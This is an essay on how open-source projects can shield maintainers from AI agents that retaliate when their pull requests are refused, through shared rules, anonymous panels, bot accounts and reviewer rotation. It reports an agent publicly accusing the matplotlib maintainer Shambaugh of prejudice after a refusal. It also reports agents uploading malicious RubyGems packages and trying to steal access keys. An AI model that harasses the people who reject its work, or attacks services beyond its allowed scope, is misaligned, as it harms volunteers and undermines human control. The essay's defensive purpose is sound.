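| No agents acting alone (LLVM, matplotlib) | By the account's profile or behaviour | An honest person has to prove they are human, or a disguised agent gets through |
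| The contributor must understand the work (LLVM) | By asking questions | An honest person can answer, but so can many agents |
| Contributors must disclose AI use (curl) | By looking for a statement, then guessing whether it is true | An honest person faces an accusation of concealment, or a false statement goes unnoticed |
| The work must meet a stated limit or test | By counting or running the test | Nothing, if the rule applies to everyone |

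Rules about the work also have drawbacks. Somebody has to examine the submission, an agent can quickly revise it until it meets every stated test, and a technical standard can't reserve an easy task for a beginner. The code submitted to matplotlib had passed the automated tests, and the maintainers found their technical reason to reject it only after more discussion. If Shambaugh had given that reason at the start, the agent could not so easily have claimed prejudice, though it could have argued over the benchmarks.

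When a submission plainly breaks a rule about the work, a reviewer should therefore rely on that rule. A rule about the submitter is safe to use when the account openly identifies itself as an agent. When a reviewer only suspects an agent, a good procedure is the one Hora and colleagues quote from the policy of Vitest, a testing tool. Maintainers label the submission "maybe automated", and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. An honest contributor who is labeled by mistake only has to reply once. A disguised agent may reply too, so the procedure protects people from false accusations better than it keeps agents out.

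### Rewriting a refusal

Consider an invented refusal of the kind that a tired volunteer might write:

> I don't believe a human wrote this, and I'm not spending my weekend reviewing a bot's code. Closing.

It contains a guess about the submitter, a complaint about the reviewer's own time, and no rule. Under a policy with the parts described above, the same reviewer could paste this instead:

> We are closing this pull request under rule 2 of our contribution policy (version of 1 October 2026), which the maintainers adopted together. The rule requires a person to submit each change and answer questions about it, because we need someone who can help if the change causes problems later. This account's profile describes it as an autonomous agent. A person who has read and tested this change is welcome to submit it. You can dispute the closure by writing to the appeals address in the policy,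 and a different maintainer will reply.

The new text cites a statement on the account's profile, which anyone can check, instead of the reviewer's belief. If a profile has no such statement, the reviewer should ask who is responsible for the change and leave the request open for a few days. "We" is accurate because the maintainers adopted the rule together. The invitation to resubmit answers part of the discrimination charge in advance, and the appeals address lets the operator complain without contacting the reviewer.

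An outsider can still identify the reviewer in several ways. On GitHub, the reviewer's account name appears beside both the comment and the closure. Earlier comments on the pull request may show who was handling it, and so may the linked issue if the reviewer wrote it, as Shambaugh had. If one person usually looks after that part of the code, outsiders will guess that person. If the policy file is in the project's repository, its public change history shows who wrote and approved the rule. Closing the request through a project account would remove the reviewer's name from the closure, but not these other clues.

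## Issuing decisions in the name of a committee or project

A project account protects a reviewer only if outsiders believe that several people might have made the decision, and the honest way to create that belief is to have several people decide. Groups take longer than a single reviewer, so a project may want to reserve group decisions for refusals that require judgement. One person can still use the project account to close submissions that plainly break a written rule.

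### How a group takes over a decision

Before its first case, the group needs to decide who may vote, how many must take part, whether votes are secret, who writes the reasons and which account delivers the result.

A voter can be hidden only among the people who are eligible to vote. Most software projects can't keep the list of those people secret, because past merges show who has the authority to make them, so lengthening the list protects voters better than trying to hide it. A member who sits out a case because of a conflict of interest should do so without public notice, since each known absence leaves fewer people who could have voted.

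The quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to count. If a group of five requires all five, one member's absence can delay a decision, and outsiders know that everybody took part. With a quorum of three, the group can act sooner and outsiders can't tell which members took part. But two members can then reject a submission by outvoting the third.

Votes can be secret from outsiders, from the other members, or from both. Secrecy from outsiders does more to prevent retaliation. Secrecy within the group limits what a member can leak, but members who have just discussed a case usually know how the others voted.

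In 2022, Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, had to choose whether to make more of its votes secret. It already kept votes for project leader secret, but in other votes it published each developer's name and ballot, and several developers had said during a 2021 vote that this made them uncomfortable. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2022), supporters of secrecy expected results that better reflected what developers wanted. Opponents replied that a system transparent only to a few people is undemocratic, and that no vote can be both fully secret and fully transparent.

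The winning proposal hides who cast which ballot but still publishes the ballots so that anyone can recount them. It also lets developers confirm that their own ballot was included. The proposal beat "none of the above" by 185 to 61. It needed a majority of three to one and passed with two votes to spare. It beat the option of keeping votes public by only 142 to 107.

Public votes don't always show what people think, either. An essay in Books & Ideas draws on interviews with members of the EU's Council, where national ministers vote on laws. It found that publicity quite often led ministers to hide that they had been in the minority.

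One member usually drafts the reasons for a decision, and the others should edit them, because phrasing or specialist knowledge can point to the author. The text should give the rule and the evidence and leave out who argued what. Routine refusals can use standard closing text, which doesn't point to any one member.

The committee should post its decision from a project account. If the chair posts it from a personal account, the chair will look like the person who made it, even if they voted against it.

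### What a five-member panel gives away

Suppose five publicly named maintainers refuse an agent's pull request by majority vote. If outsiders know nothing else, the chance that a particular maintainer voted to refuse is the number of votes for refusal divided by five.

| What the panel publishes | Votes for refusal | Chance that a given member voted to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| "Refused, 5–0" | 5 | 100% |
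| "Refused, 4–1" | 4 | 80% |
| "Refused, 3–2" | 3 | 60% |
| "Refused by three members", without names | 2 or 3 | 40% or 60% |
| "Refused", under a quorum of three | 2 to 5 | Depends on what outsiders assume about turnout and agreement |

A published 5–0 vote to refuse exposes every member, because an attacker can pick any of them and be sure that person voted to refuse. After a 3–2 vote, an attacker who picks at random has a 40% chance of accusing someone who wanted to accept the work. A bare "refused" reveals least, since outsiders don't know who took part. But it protects members only if the panel sometimes splits or decides with some members missing. If outsiders know all five nearly always attend and agree, they will treat every refusal as a 5–0 vote.

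Panels applying a clear rule will often be unanimous, and a unanimous tally reveals how every member voted. A panel is safer if it publishes no tallies for individual cases. Publishing them only for split decisions doesn't work, because outsiders would know that the others were unanimous.

Members can also expose one another. If both members who lost a 3–2 vote say publicly how they voted, everyone knows how the other three voted. After a 4–1 vote, one such remark is enough. Members should therefore agree in advance not to reveal their own votes. This promise is hardest to keep when someone who voted to accept is attacked for a rejection, because the obvious defence is to reveal that vote, which exposes their colleagues.

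The content of a decision can also point to one member, even if nobody on the panel talks. Suppose only one of the five panel members understands the project's numerical code, and the refusal explains a subtle rounding error. Outsiders will attribute the decision to that member, regardless of the quorum. The panel can reduce this risk by citing a test that anyone can run.

Timing can have the same effect. If a refusal appears ten minutes after the submission, when only one member was active on the site, outsiders have little reason to believe that a group discussed it. And if the quorum is three and only three members were active all week, outsiders can work out exactly who took part. Releasing all decisions at a fixed hour, at least a day after each submission, removes the first clue. The panel can remove the second only by waiting until more members are active.

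### The Oversight Board and the courts

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and many of its cases are contentious enough to endanger the people who decide them. Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), members' names are public, but the five who decide each case remain anonymous "to ensure the safety and security of members". The board assigns members at random where it can and requires all five to vote, with no abstentions. Its decisions include dissenting views without naming the dissenters. The board also generally withholds the names of members who did not take part, so that outsiders cannot identify the panel by elimination.

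Under the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Review and Policy Guidance* (2024), a panel's leader is the member who has gone longest without leading one. The leader drafts the decision or asks another panelist to do so, the other panelists comment, and then all board members can suggest edits. A majority of the board can send the case to a new panel. Otherwise the board's staff publish the decision. With so many people editing the text, its style should be a weaker clue to who sat on the panel. A panel may also ask a board member outside it for expert advice. A software project could copy this rule to use a specialist's knowledge without giving the specialist a vote.

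One of the board's rules makes it easier to guess who sat on a panel. At least one panelist must come from the region that the post mainly affects, and the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* listed 20 people in April 2026, only two of them from Latin America. If the board fills the regional seat first and draws the other four at random, each of those two members has about a 61% chance of sitting on a Latin American case. If it drew all five seats at random, the chance would be 25%. A software project creates the same problem if it requires every panel to include someone who maintains the affected code.

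When panels are secret, outsiders also can't check how the board chooses them. Diritti Comparati's *The Facebook Oversight Board* argues that this damages the board's credibility, because nobody can confirm that panels are as diverse as promised. It describes an American on every panel as very likely, since Americans hold five of the 20 seats. A random draw would leave Americans off about one panel in five, but outsiders can't check how often that happens.

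The Statute of the Court of Justice of the European Union, as amended up to 2019, requires each judgment to give reasons and to name the judges who took part. The Court's President and its Registrar, who heads its administration, sign the judgment. Deliberations "shall be and shall remain secret", so the Court does not reveal how each judge voted. A chamber of five can decide with three judges, and the number sitting must always be odd, which prevents ties.

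These articles don't mention dissents. The slides of a university course, *EU Law in Action* (2022), cite the secrecy rule as the reason the Court never publishes them. Judges who can't agree decide by simple majority and still issue a single judgment. When five judges sit, an outsider therefore knows that at least three supported the result, but not which ones.

Courts differ in whether they reveal individual judges' views. Opinio Juris' *The Inferior Quality of ECJ Decisions* (2007) describes French courts as never disclosing disagreement, while British appeal judges traditionally each wrote their own opinion. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the ECJ, publishes signed dissents.

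Protection from retaliation has long been an argument for anonymous judgments. *Dissenting and Individual Opinions in the I.C.J* (1956) sets out the argument that secret deliberations are not enough, because judges whose votes are public remain open to "all kinds of pressure". EU judges serve renewable terms and depend on governments for reappointment, so a judge could lose the job over a published vote. The 1956 article adds that a judgment carries less weight if people know that the judges disagreed.

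Critics reply that compromise weakens a single text. Diritti Comparati's *Opinion 2/13 of the CJEU* reports that many people blame secrecy for poor reasoning in the Court's judgments, because a text written to satisfy everyone becomes less clear. The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent* acknowledges that judges who expect a public dissent may sharpen their arguments. But it also cites a study by Øyvind Stiansen and a co-author that found evidence in favour of courts speaking with one voice.

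The critics' objection matters little for a refused pull request, because the reasons are usually a few sentences applying an existing rule. It matters more when a panel interprets an unclear rule for the first time. The panel could then follow the Oversight Board and publish the minority's arguments without names. In a group of five, however, regular contributors may recognise whose arguments they are, and a hostile agent could quote them as proof that the refusal was wrong.

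### Project accounts and bots on code platforms

A GitHub organisation has a name and a page, but it can't log in, so an account has to post comments on its behalf. GitHub's terms have long barred people from sharing a personal login, but they allow machine accounts for automated work. One person registers a machine account and is responsible for it, and several people may direct its work.

A project can also install a GitHub App, a program with its own name and limited permissions, whose comments carry a "bot" label. The simplest option is a script in GitHub Actions, the platform's automation service, which posts under a generic bot name by default. All three can paste the standard text, close a pull request and lock the conversation.

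Whether a bot conceals which maintainer made a decision depends mostly on how maintainers tell it to act. Many projects use bots that close a pull request when a maintainer adds a particular label, but the request's public timeline shows who added it. A command typed in the comments also identifies the maintainer. If a maintainer starts a script by hand in a public repository, the record of that run shows which account started it.

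A safer arrangement keeps the instruction out of public view. The maintainers vote in a private channel or repository, and the bot carries out the result at the next scheduled time. For rules a script can check alone, such as a limit on open pull requests, no maintainer needs to give an instruction. The script may make mistakes, so contributors need a way to reach a person.

A bot can't hide who commented on the pull request before the vote, and other public clues remain:

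- Many repositories contain a file that lists who is responsible for each part of the code.
- The bot's script has a change history showing who wrote it, if it is in a public repository.
- GitHub emails comments to people who follow a discussion, so deleting a comment posted from the wrong account doesn't remove every copy.

A project account hides who made a decision from the public, but not from the project's owners, the platform, a court that orders disclosure or an intruder who gets in. The bot's server may log who sent each instruction, the chat service keeps the discussion, and GitHub gives an organisation's owners an audit log of members' actions. The project should restrict access to these records and delete what it no longer needs, but keep a private note of who took part in each decision so that it can investigate complaints.

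Neither of the two detailed cases of agents pressuring maintainers involved a refusal from a project account, so there is no direct evidence that such a refusal would have stopped the agent. At matplotlib, the linked issue would still have pointed to Shambaugh.

### Giving people someone to talk to

A refusal from an account that doesn't name a person can look evasive. An honest contributor who doesn't understand the decision may have nobody to ask, and may suspect that no human looked at the work.

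Large platforms show that this concern is justified. In a decision about a disabled Instagram account, the Oversight Board (2026) described public comments from people who had lost accounts for reasons they didn't understand and whose appeals failed within moments. The case concerned threats against a journalist, who had to use her connections at Meta to get the company to act. When official channels fail, people look for someone inside the organisation they can reach personally. A project that hides its reviewers and ignores its appeals address would encourage contributors to search for the reviewers.

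A project can avoid this by naming a contact who takes no part in decisions. Oversight Board members similarly pass outside inquiries to the executive director instead of answering them. In a software project, the contact would explain the rule, correct obvious mistakes of fact and forward appeals. The contact needs access to the panel's reasons but not to the record of who voted, and can then truthfully tell an angry operator that they didn't make the decision and don't know who voted for it. Being named carries some risk, so the contact should be a willing volunteer or a paid staff member.

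The notice itself can answer some of the suspicion. The Oversight Board recommends that platforms tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, how to appeal and what part automation played. An invented notice for a software project might read:

> The maintainers have refused this pull request under rule 4 of our contribution policy (version of 1 October 2026), which limits each contributor to three open requests. You had nine open when we decided. At least three maintainers took part in the decision, and a bot posted this notice. We do not read replies here. Our contributor contact, named in the policy, can answer questions and does not vote on submissions. You can appeal through the policy page within 30 days, and a person will read your reasons.

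The contributor learns from this notice that people made the decision and whom to ask about it, but not who voted. The statement about automation has to be true, so if a script refused the request without a vote, the project should explain that instead.

Appeal decisions should also come from the project account, without names. The Oversight Board warns against running an appeal through the same automated process that produced the first result, and the obvious alternative is to have different people decide it. But if a panel of five sends every appeal to the two members who did not vote on the original decision, naming those two reveals the three who did.

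## Who is attacked when a group decides

A contributor whose submission is rejected can still attack a panel member without knowing how the panel voted. Group decisions might reduce retaliation, or might only move it from the person who handled the submission to whoever seems to lead the group. Researchers have studied this with games in which a committee divides money unfairly and the losers can take some of it back.

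### How people divide blame within a group

Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2015), in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, ran three such experiments. In the first, 96 people played 20 rounds in four sessions. In each round, a randomly drawn committee of five received £23 or £25 to divide between itself and the other 18 or 20 players. One randomly drawn committee member proposed a split, and all five voted on it, with unequal weights. If it passed, each of the other players had 30 points to spend on reducing the committee members' pay. Punishing cost them nothing, and they never learned how any member had voted.

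When the committee kept £15 or more, about 80% of the punishment decisions targeted the proposer, regardless of how much each member's vote counted. A proposer with 2% of the votes received about a fifth of the punishment, while a member with the same share who had not made the proposal received almost none. The other main target was the member with the most votes.

In some rounds the researchers hid who had made the proposal. The players then spread their punishment more or less at random, but they hardly punished less. On average, they used 26.7 of their 30 points when they knew neither the proposer nor the voting weights, 27.1 when they knew only the weights, and 29.2 when they knew both. These differences were not statistically significant. But punishment was free and close to the maximum throughout, which left little room for a large difference. Free punishment is a reasonable model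 of an attack by an AI agent, which also costs its operator almost nothing.

A second experiment, with 24 people, tested whether players blamed the proposer because they had worked out that the other members had little choice. In some rounds, voting down an unfair proposal led to an equal split, so the others could easily have stopped it. In other rounds, voting it down left everybody with nothing. This difference had little effect on whom players blamed. In both versions, the proposer of an unfair split received more than 13 points on average, even when the committee rejected the proposal, while each other member received at most 2.3. In the third experiment, 1,004 people in the UK guessed how a committee had divided a donation between two charities. Their guesses were closer to what the proposer wanted, which suggests that people think the proposer has the most influence.

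The proposer's nearest equivalent on a review panel is the member who recommends refusal or the chair who signs it. None of the experiments included a chair, so this is an analogy, but evidence from politics supports it. Duch and colleagues describe a follow-up analysis of the British survey, conducted under a coalition government. Respondents who recognised the proposer's influence gave the prime minister's party all the credit or blame for the economy and gave its partner none.

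Public votes add other ways to single people out. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, put 144 students into groups of six. In each group, three members voted one after another, in view of the rest, on whether all six would get 5 points each or the voters would get 9 each and the non-voters 1 each. One of the three non-voters could then give up one point to deduct up to seven points from the voters.

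When the unfair split won, non-voters took an average of 2.12 points from the pivotal voter, whose vote completed the majority. They took 1.72 from the other supporter who voted before the result was decided, 0.86 from a third supporter who voted after it was decided, and 0.15 from a voter who opposed the split.

Some voters avoided casting the deciding vote. Forty-three voters always chose the unfair split when they voted last and their vote was decisive. Nine of them chose the fair split when they voted second after an unfair first vote, which left the decision, and most of the blame, to the third voter. Second voters who did this earned 7.75 points on average, compared with 7.10 for those who completed the unfair majority themselves. On a panel that votes openly and in turn, members have the same incentive to leave an unpopular refusal to a colleague.

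People may not always place extra blame on the pivotal voter. In *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, Kraus (2026) ran a modified version of the experiment with 270 people, who took the most points from whoever first voted for the unfair split (2.30 on average, against 1.82 from the pivotal voter). Kraus had added a preselected option, assigned some roles by school grades, and had people respond to actual votes instead of every possible sequence, so it isn't clear why the result differed. Kraus also cites a later experiment with larger groups that reproduced the original finding.

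A review panel can protect both the first voter and the pivotal one by holding simultaneous secret votes, because people can identify either only if they see the votes in order. The panel then doesn't need to know which of the two is more likely to be attacked. Delegating the decision is a worse solution. Bartling and Fischbacher (2008) found in *Shifting the Blame* that people who delegate an unpopular choice also shift the blame for it, so a chair who passes every awkward refusal to a junior reviewer makes that reviewer the target.

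All these games probably overstate how much blame falls on individuals, because players could only take money from particular people. Someone angry at a software project can attack the project instead.

### Whether AI agents blame groups in the same way

The punishers in these experiments were people. Nobody appears to have tested how AI agents react when a committee turns them down, although some recent experiments come close.

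Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted AI agents, most of them built on OpenAI's models, into arbitrary groups and had them share points over ten rounds. When a group member later fell into disgrace, the agents punished that member but not the rest of the group. Agents also used individual records when they had them. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models favoured a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favoured the group member. But most models also extended the favouritism they had seen within their group to strangers who carried its label.

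These results suggest that an agent that can identify the responsible member may target only that person, and that an agent without individual records may judge members by their group. But withholding points is very different from publishing an attack, and Chen's agents knew who the offender was. The attack on Shambaugh doesn't show whom an agent would target after a group decision, because his was the only name attached to the closure.

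Other tests suggest that agents may not copy human habits of blame. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had pairs of agents make risky choices together and then divide the credit or blame, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Both people and agents held the partner who took more risk more responsible, but people did so more strongly after a loss and agents more strongly after a gain. All 800 agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3, which is well behind current ones, and they were judging their own joint decisions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also reports that language models playing a four-person game did not use punishment as the people in the original study had.

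### What happened when ANI sued the Wikimedia Foundation

In July 2024 the Indian news agency ANI (Asian News International) sued the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, over statements about ANI on the site. ANI also sued three Wikipedia users, whom it described as administrators. Mondaq reports that it sought ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) in damages. The case put pressure on both an institution and its pseudonymous volunteers. It was a dispute between people over an article, not retaliation by an AI agent, but an AI agent's operator with a grievance could bring a similar suit.

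The Foundation told the court that it had no connection with the three users. On 20 August the judge ordered it to give ANI their subscriber details within two weeks, according to a later order in the Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Wikimedia Foundation Inc & Ors* (2024). The Foundation appealed. According to Mondaq, the judge had threatened to restrict Wikipedia's operations in India when the Foundation did not comply.

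The appeal judges worried that ANI would have nobody to sue. An intermediary, a service that carries other people's words, can often avoid liability for them. If the Foundation relied on that defence and also withheld the users' names, nobody would have to defend the statements. Bar and Bench quotes the court calling this "a cloak to hide behind the veil of anonymity". But according to the encyclopedia article *Asian News International v. Wikimedia Foundation*, the court also warned that the Foundation would lose its legal protection as an intermediary if it defended the text itself.

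Bar and Bench's *Wikipedia agrees to share details with Delhi High Court* reports that in October the Foundation offered to give the details to the court alone, in a sealed envelope. In a settlement of the appeal on 11 November, the Foundation agreed to email the court summons to the three users itself, file their details under seal, and give ANI a copy with those details blacked out. This let the suit continue without immediately revealing the users to ANI, but ANI kept the right to ask the judge for the sealed information.

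Disclosing names to a court under seal may only delay their exposure. Bar and Bench's *ANI versus Wikipedia* describes an earlier copyright suit in which the messaging service Telegram gave a court its users' details in a sealed envelope. The teacher who had brought the case then asked the court to add those users to the suit.

The suit against the Foundation was still pending on 15 December 2025, 17 months after it began, when the Delhi High Court scheduled the next hearing for March 2026. Five lawyers appeared for the Foundation that day and four for one of the users. The court's order does not mention who was paying that user's lawyers.

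### What an institution can absorb

The Foundation could afford to appeal, negotiate and keep lawyers on a case for more than a year. Few volunteers could do that over an edit or a refused pull request. An institution can also have staff answer journalists, so that the person under attack doesn't have to handle interview requests.

Security work is also easier to share. On 11 May 2026 AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a service where programmers share Ruby code. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributes the uploads to agents that OpenAI was running internally. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) quotes a member of the project's security team as saying that the team had been dealing with the attack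 for hours. The maintainers suspended new sign-ups for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026).

The RubyGems attack was not retaliation. Nobody had refused the agents anything, and they seem to have been gathering information from the web. But it gives an idea of how much work an attack on a whole project can create. A maintainer working alone might have had to choose between staying up all night and leaving the service exposed.

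Many software projects have no staff, money or legal existence of their own. When someone attacks such a project, whichever volunteer reads its mail has to respond. A small project can partly solve this by joining a nonprofit host that holds funds and signs contracts for several projects, but it should ask whether the host would also pay for a lawyer.

Even a wealthy institution may disclose its members' names. A court can order it to, and resisting may threaten the whole service, as the Foundation found in India. The institution's interests can also differ from its members'. The November settlement stated that complying with it would not make the Foundation liable for the users' actions. The users kept their right to defend themselves but got no similar protection.

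A project should therefore tell reviewers, before they join, which records it keeps about them and what it would do if a court asked for those records. It can't promise never to disclose them, but it can promise to warn reviewers first where the law allows, to challenge demands that are too broad, and to ask for a sealed filing.

A hostile litigant would also want the project's private notes on who took part in each decision. Before any dispute arises, the project should set a date for deleting these notes, because destroying evidence after a suit begins is illegal in many countries.

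### Protecting the people who speak for the group

Some of these protections take almost no effort. Besides issuing refusals from the project account, the panel should keep the name of whoever proposed each refusal out of public minutes. That removes the clue that players in the experiments used most. The panel can also rotate who drafts decisions, so that anyone who learns who wrote one can't assume the same person wrote the rest.

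If the group needs a spokesperson, its non-voting contact can serve, and the role should change hands every few months. Announcements should give the role and a shared address instead of a personal name, because old statements stay online long after a term ends. During an attack, the project account should take over until the attack stops, because putting forward a new spokesperson would give the attacker a second target.

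Legal cover means a written promise, made in advance, to pay for a lawyer and any damages if somebody sues a member over work done for the group. The insurance that many nonprofits buy for their boards may provide this. The group should check that the policy covers volunteers and lawsuits in other countries. An institution and its members may want different outcomes, so members should be able to choose a lawyer who represents only them.

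The group should also agree on its response before anything happens. Few people could write a good reply on the day they became a target, as Shambaugh did. A colleague can save copies of the hostile material, read incoming messages and pass on only what the target needs to see. Any physical threat should go to the police at once. The project account can then post a single statement, such as this invented one:

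> An automated account has accused one of our members of bias over a pull request. The project refused that request under rule 2 of its contribution policy and is responsible for the decision. We do not discuss how individual members vote. We ask people to send questions to our contributor contact and leave individual members alone.

The group should word its statement the same way whether or not the accused member voted to refuse, so that readers can't infer that member's vote from what the statement omits. The accused member should have a say in whether the statement goes out, since replying to an attack that few people have seen may spread it further.

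### Ten attacks a year on a panel of five

All the figures in the table come from an invented example that shows how much the choice of a public face matters. In the example, a panel of five faces ten attacks a year, far more than most projects should expect, and each attack is aimed at one person. A visible chair or spokesperson draws 60% of the attacks, roughly the proposer's share of punishment in the second experiment by Duch and colleagues when the unfair split passed. The remaining attacks fall evenly on the other four members.

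| Arrangement | Expected attacks on the chair or spokesperson | Expected attacks on each other panel member |
|---|---|---|
| No chair | None | 2 |
| Permanent chair who votes | 6 | 1 |
| Chair rotates equally among the five | 2 on each member over the year | None, since everyone takes a turn |
| Permanent spokesperson who doesn't vote | 6 | 0.8 |

The attacks total ten in every row. If hiding the proposer reduced attacks as much as it reduced punishment in the first experiment by Duch and colleagues, the total would fall to about nine. A panel should therefore expect group decisions mainly to spread attacks among its members, and to do so only if no member stands out.

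Spreading attacks across a panel still helps if people can cope with one or two attacks but not with many. Suppose a volunteer would quit after the fifth attack in a year. If the target of each attack is independent of the others, a permanent chair has an 83% chance of reaching five, while any particular member of a five-person panel without a chair has a 3% chance. Attacks can still fall unevenly on the panel without a chair, with a 57% chance that at least one member will face four or more. Clustered attacks would make the distribution more uneven.

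Rotating the chair works as well as having no chair only if attackers blame whoever holds the post now. An agent that searches old announcements may find last year's chair instead, or keep pursuing the same person after their term ends. The spokesperson in the last row draws as many attacks as a permanent chair, even though they refused nothing. A project that wants a named contact should give the job to paid staff with legal cover, or publish only a shared address if it can't afford that.

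## Rotating the duty to review

Reviewers can also take turns so that no one person faces all the attacks. This takes less time than deciding every case as a panel. One person still handles each submission, but a contributor can't count on getting the same reviewer again.

### Ways to assign a reviewer

Under a fixed rota, each reviewer is on duty for a set period, such as one week in ten. This needs only one handover a week, but anyone who knows the rota can time a submission to reach a particular person. Random assignment draws a reviewer by lot for each submission, so nobody can predict who it will be. Load-weighted assignment is based partly on how much work each reviewer already has.

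GitHub's *Managing code review settings for your team* describes two methods of choosing reviewers automatically. "Round robin" picks the team member who has gone longest without a review request, regardless of how many unfinished reviews that person has. "Load balance" counts recent requests and unfinished reviews.

Rust's main repository combines several methods. According to Rust Forge's *PR Assignment*, part of the project's handbook, a program called triagebot checks which files a new pull request changes and looks up the people or teams responsible for them. If the request changes Rust's standard library, for example, the bot picks a member of the library team and posts a welcome message, which can name that person. It skips anyone who is on holiday or already has too much to review. According to Rust Forge's *Review queue tracking*, reviewers set their own limits and can leave the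 rotation by sending the bot a private message.

But a contributor can bypass all of this by asking for a reviewer by name. The bot then assigns that person, even if they have left the rotation or reached their limit. Another command makes the bot choose again. Both commands help honest contributors who know which specialist they need, but a hostile one could use them to pick a target or look for a lenient reviewer. A project that rotates reviewers for protection should let only maintainers use these commands.

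### How rotation spreads the risk

If a project assigns each submission at random to one of ten reviewers, a contributor who frightens one of them has only a one-in-ten chance of getting that person next time, so the threat gives the contributor little influence over later submissions. A quarrel is also less likely to build up between two people. Rotation doesn't protect the decision the frightened reviewer is already making. Passing that submission to a colleague would give the attacker a second chance of acceptance, so the project should have another maintainer confirm the refusal and issue it from the project account.

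Rotation also spreads the risk of retaliation among reviewers without reducing the total. If a project refuses 200 submissions a year and each refusal has a 0.5% chance of leading to retaliation, the project can expect one case a year on average, however many reviewers share the work.

| Who reviews | Refusals per person | Chance that a given person is attacked at least once | Expected attacks on the group |
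|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 63% | 1 |
| Ten reviewers with equal shares | 20 | 9.5% | 1 |
| Ten reviewers, two of whom handle 84% | 84 for each of the two, 4 for each of the others | 34% for each of the two, 2% for each of the others | 1 |

The chance that somebody is attacked during the year is 63% in every row. Rotation helps more against repeated attacks on the same person. A sole reviewer has a 26% chance of being attacked two or more times in a year, while the chance that this happens to any of ten reviewers who share the work equally is about 4%.

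The 0.5% rate keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably too high. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-value AI-generated work. Submitters protested in 4.1% of cases, counting simple requests to reopen as protests. For the attack rate to be 0.5%, about one in eight of these protests would have to be an attack. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a sole reviewer's yearly risk would be 2%, and each of ten reviewers would face 0.2%.

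The table's last row is closer to how projects work. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (Hajari, Malmir and colleagues, 2023) analysed past reviews in five large open-source projects. The busiest fifth of reviewers did about 80% of the reviews on average, and 84% in Rust. A project should therefore count how many refusals each person issues, since even a long list of reviewers may not share the work equally.

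Equal shares are not always fair, either. Reviewers for whom an attack would be especially harmful can stay off the rota.

### Evidence from bribery

Researchers have studied rotation mainly as a defence against bribery. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) reports a laboratory experiment later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004). At the University of Bonn, 54 people, mostly students, played 30 rounds of a game as either "firms" or "officials". The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could pay a small fee to offer an official up to nine talers, the game's currency. An official who accepted received three times the amount offered, and both players then ran a 0.3% risk of losing all their earnings.

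The official then chose between two options. The honest one gave the firm and the official 36 talers each. The other gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took three from each of the other 16 players in the session. A purely selfish official would always choose the honest option, so a bribe worked only if the official returned the favour.

Abbink put three firms and three officials in each group and randomly re-paired them every round. He compared nine such groups with 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. Rotation cut the average offer by 44%, from 2.93 talers to 1.65. It also cut the share of rounds in which officials chose the harmful option by 67%, from 43.3% to 14.3%.

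One reason is that firms could no longer reward a helpful official in the next round. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more after a favourable decision than after an honest one, compared with 1.20 more under rotation. These effects are large, but players were not randomly assigned to the two rules, and the game left out the cost of training people for unfamiliar work.

In later experiments, rotation affected officials more consistently than it affected the people bribing them. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that officials in both countries returned favours less often under rotation, and that German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes. Rotation may therefore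 make reviewers harder to influence without discouraging outsiders from trying.

Outside the laboratory, people can interfere with the rotation. At Madagascar's main port, the rules required customs to assign import declarations to inspectors at random. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) found that 10% of declarations were assigned in breach of this rule. The researchers argue that brokers, who submit declarations for importers, bribed staff to get the inspectors they preferred. Those inspectors cleared the brokers' goods faster and reported fraud less often.

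In November 2017 customs had an outside company make the random assignments, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared. The pairings returned about four months later, because customs IT staff had found a way to withhold declarations from the company. About 7% of declarations avoided random assignment this way.

A software project can check for the same problem by comparing its list of submissions with the bot's list of assignments. It can also look for unlikely pairings. With ten reviewers, a contributor who sends 20 submissions should get each reviewer about twice. Only about one such contributor in 240 would get the same reviewer eight or more times by chance.

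### How far the findings apply to threats

Rotation hinders bribery by making it harder for the two sides to keep cooperating. Threats don't require the reviewer's cooperation, so an attacker can still punish a reviewer they will never meet again, and may have good reason to.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models this situation. One lasting player pressures a series of officials, each of whom decides once. The player can offer money and can punish anyone who refuses, for example through a smear campaign. Punishing an official leaves the player worse off in the short run and can't reverse the refusal. But later officials see the punishment and become more willing to give in, so it can benefit the player overall. This can work with as few as two officials, even if they initially think the player is unlikely to carry out threats.

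A rota of reviewers resembles this series of officials, so rotation alone doesn't remove the incentive to attack one reviewer to intimidate the others. Keeping attacks secret from the other reviewers might weaken the threat, but those reviewers need to know about the danger. In the model, some officials never give in, and the more of them there are, the less the attacker gains from a fearsome reputation. A clear written rule is therefore a better solution, because it can make every reviewer behave more like those officials by leaving little room to give in.

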